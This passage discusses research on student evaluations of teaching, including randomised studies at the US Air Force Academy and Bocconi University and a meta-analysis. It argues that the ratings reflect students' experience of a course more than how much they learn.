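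In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. The records cover more than 10,000 students, according to Orzel's *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*. Professors with better student ratings tended to have students who did better in the current course, but the ratings poorly predicted how those students did in later courses. Professors whose students did especially well in the introductory course had, on average, students who did slightly worse afterwards.

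Bocconi University in Italy also assigned students to teachers at random. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, estimated that students of the best teachers outperformed students of the worst by about 43% of a standard deviation in later courses. Teachers who were more effective by this measure tended to get worse ratings. Braga and colleagues argue that students rate how good the course was for them at the time, and a demanding course that helps them later may not be enjoyable.

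If that explanation is right, the ratings measure students' experience of a course rather than their learning. The ratings also varied with the weather, which is a confound however the ratings are interpreted, because weather isn't part of the teaching.

In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies of courses taught in several sections and concluded that student ratings and learning are unrelated. The relationship at Bocconi was negative, but under either result, choosing teachers with higher ratings would not help students learn more.

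Students who rate a teacher have attended for a whole term and have a stake in what they learn, so the usual complaints about raters who skim two replies and have no stake in either don't apply to them. But they don't yet know how they will do in the next course. A university could ask them to rate the teacher again a year later, when they would know, although they still wouldn't know how much they would have learned from another teacher.
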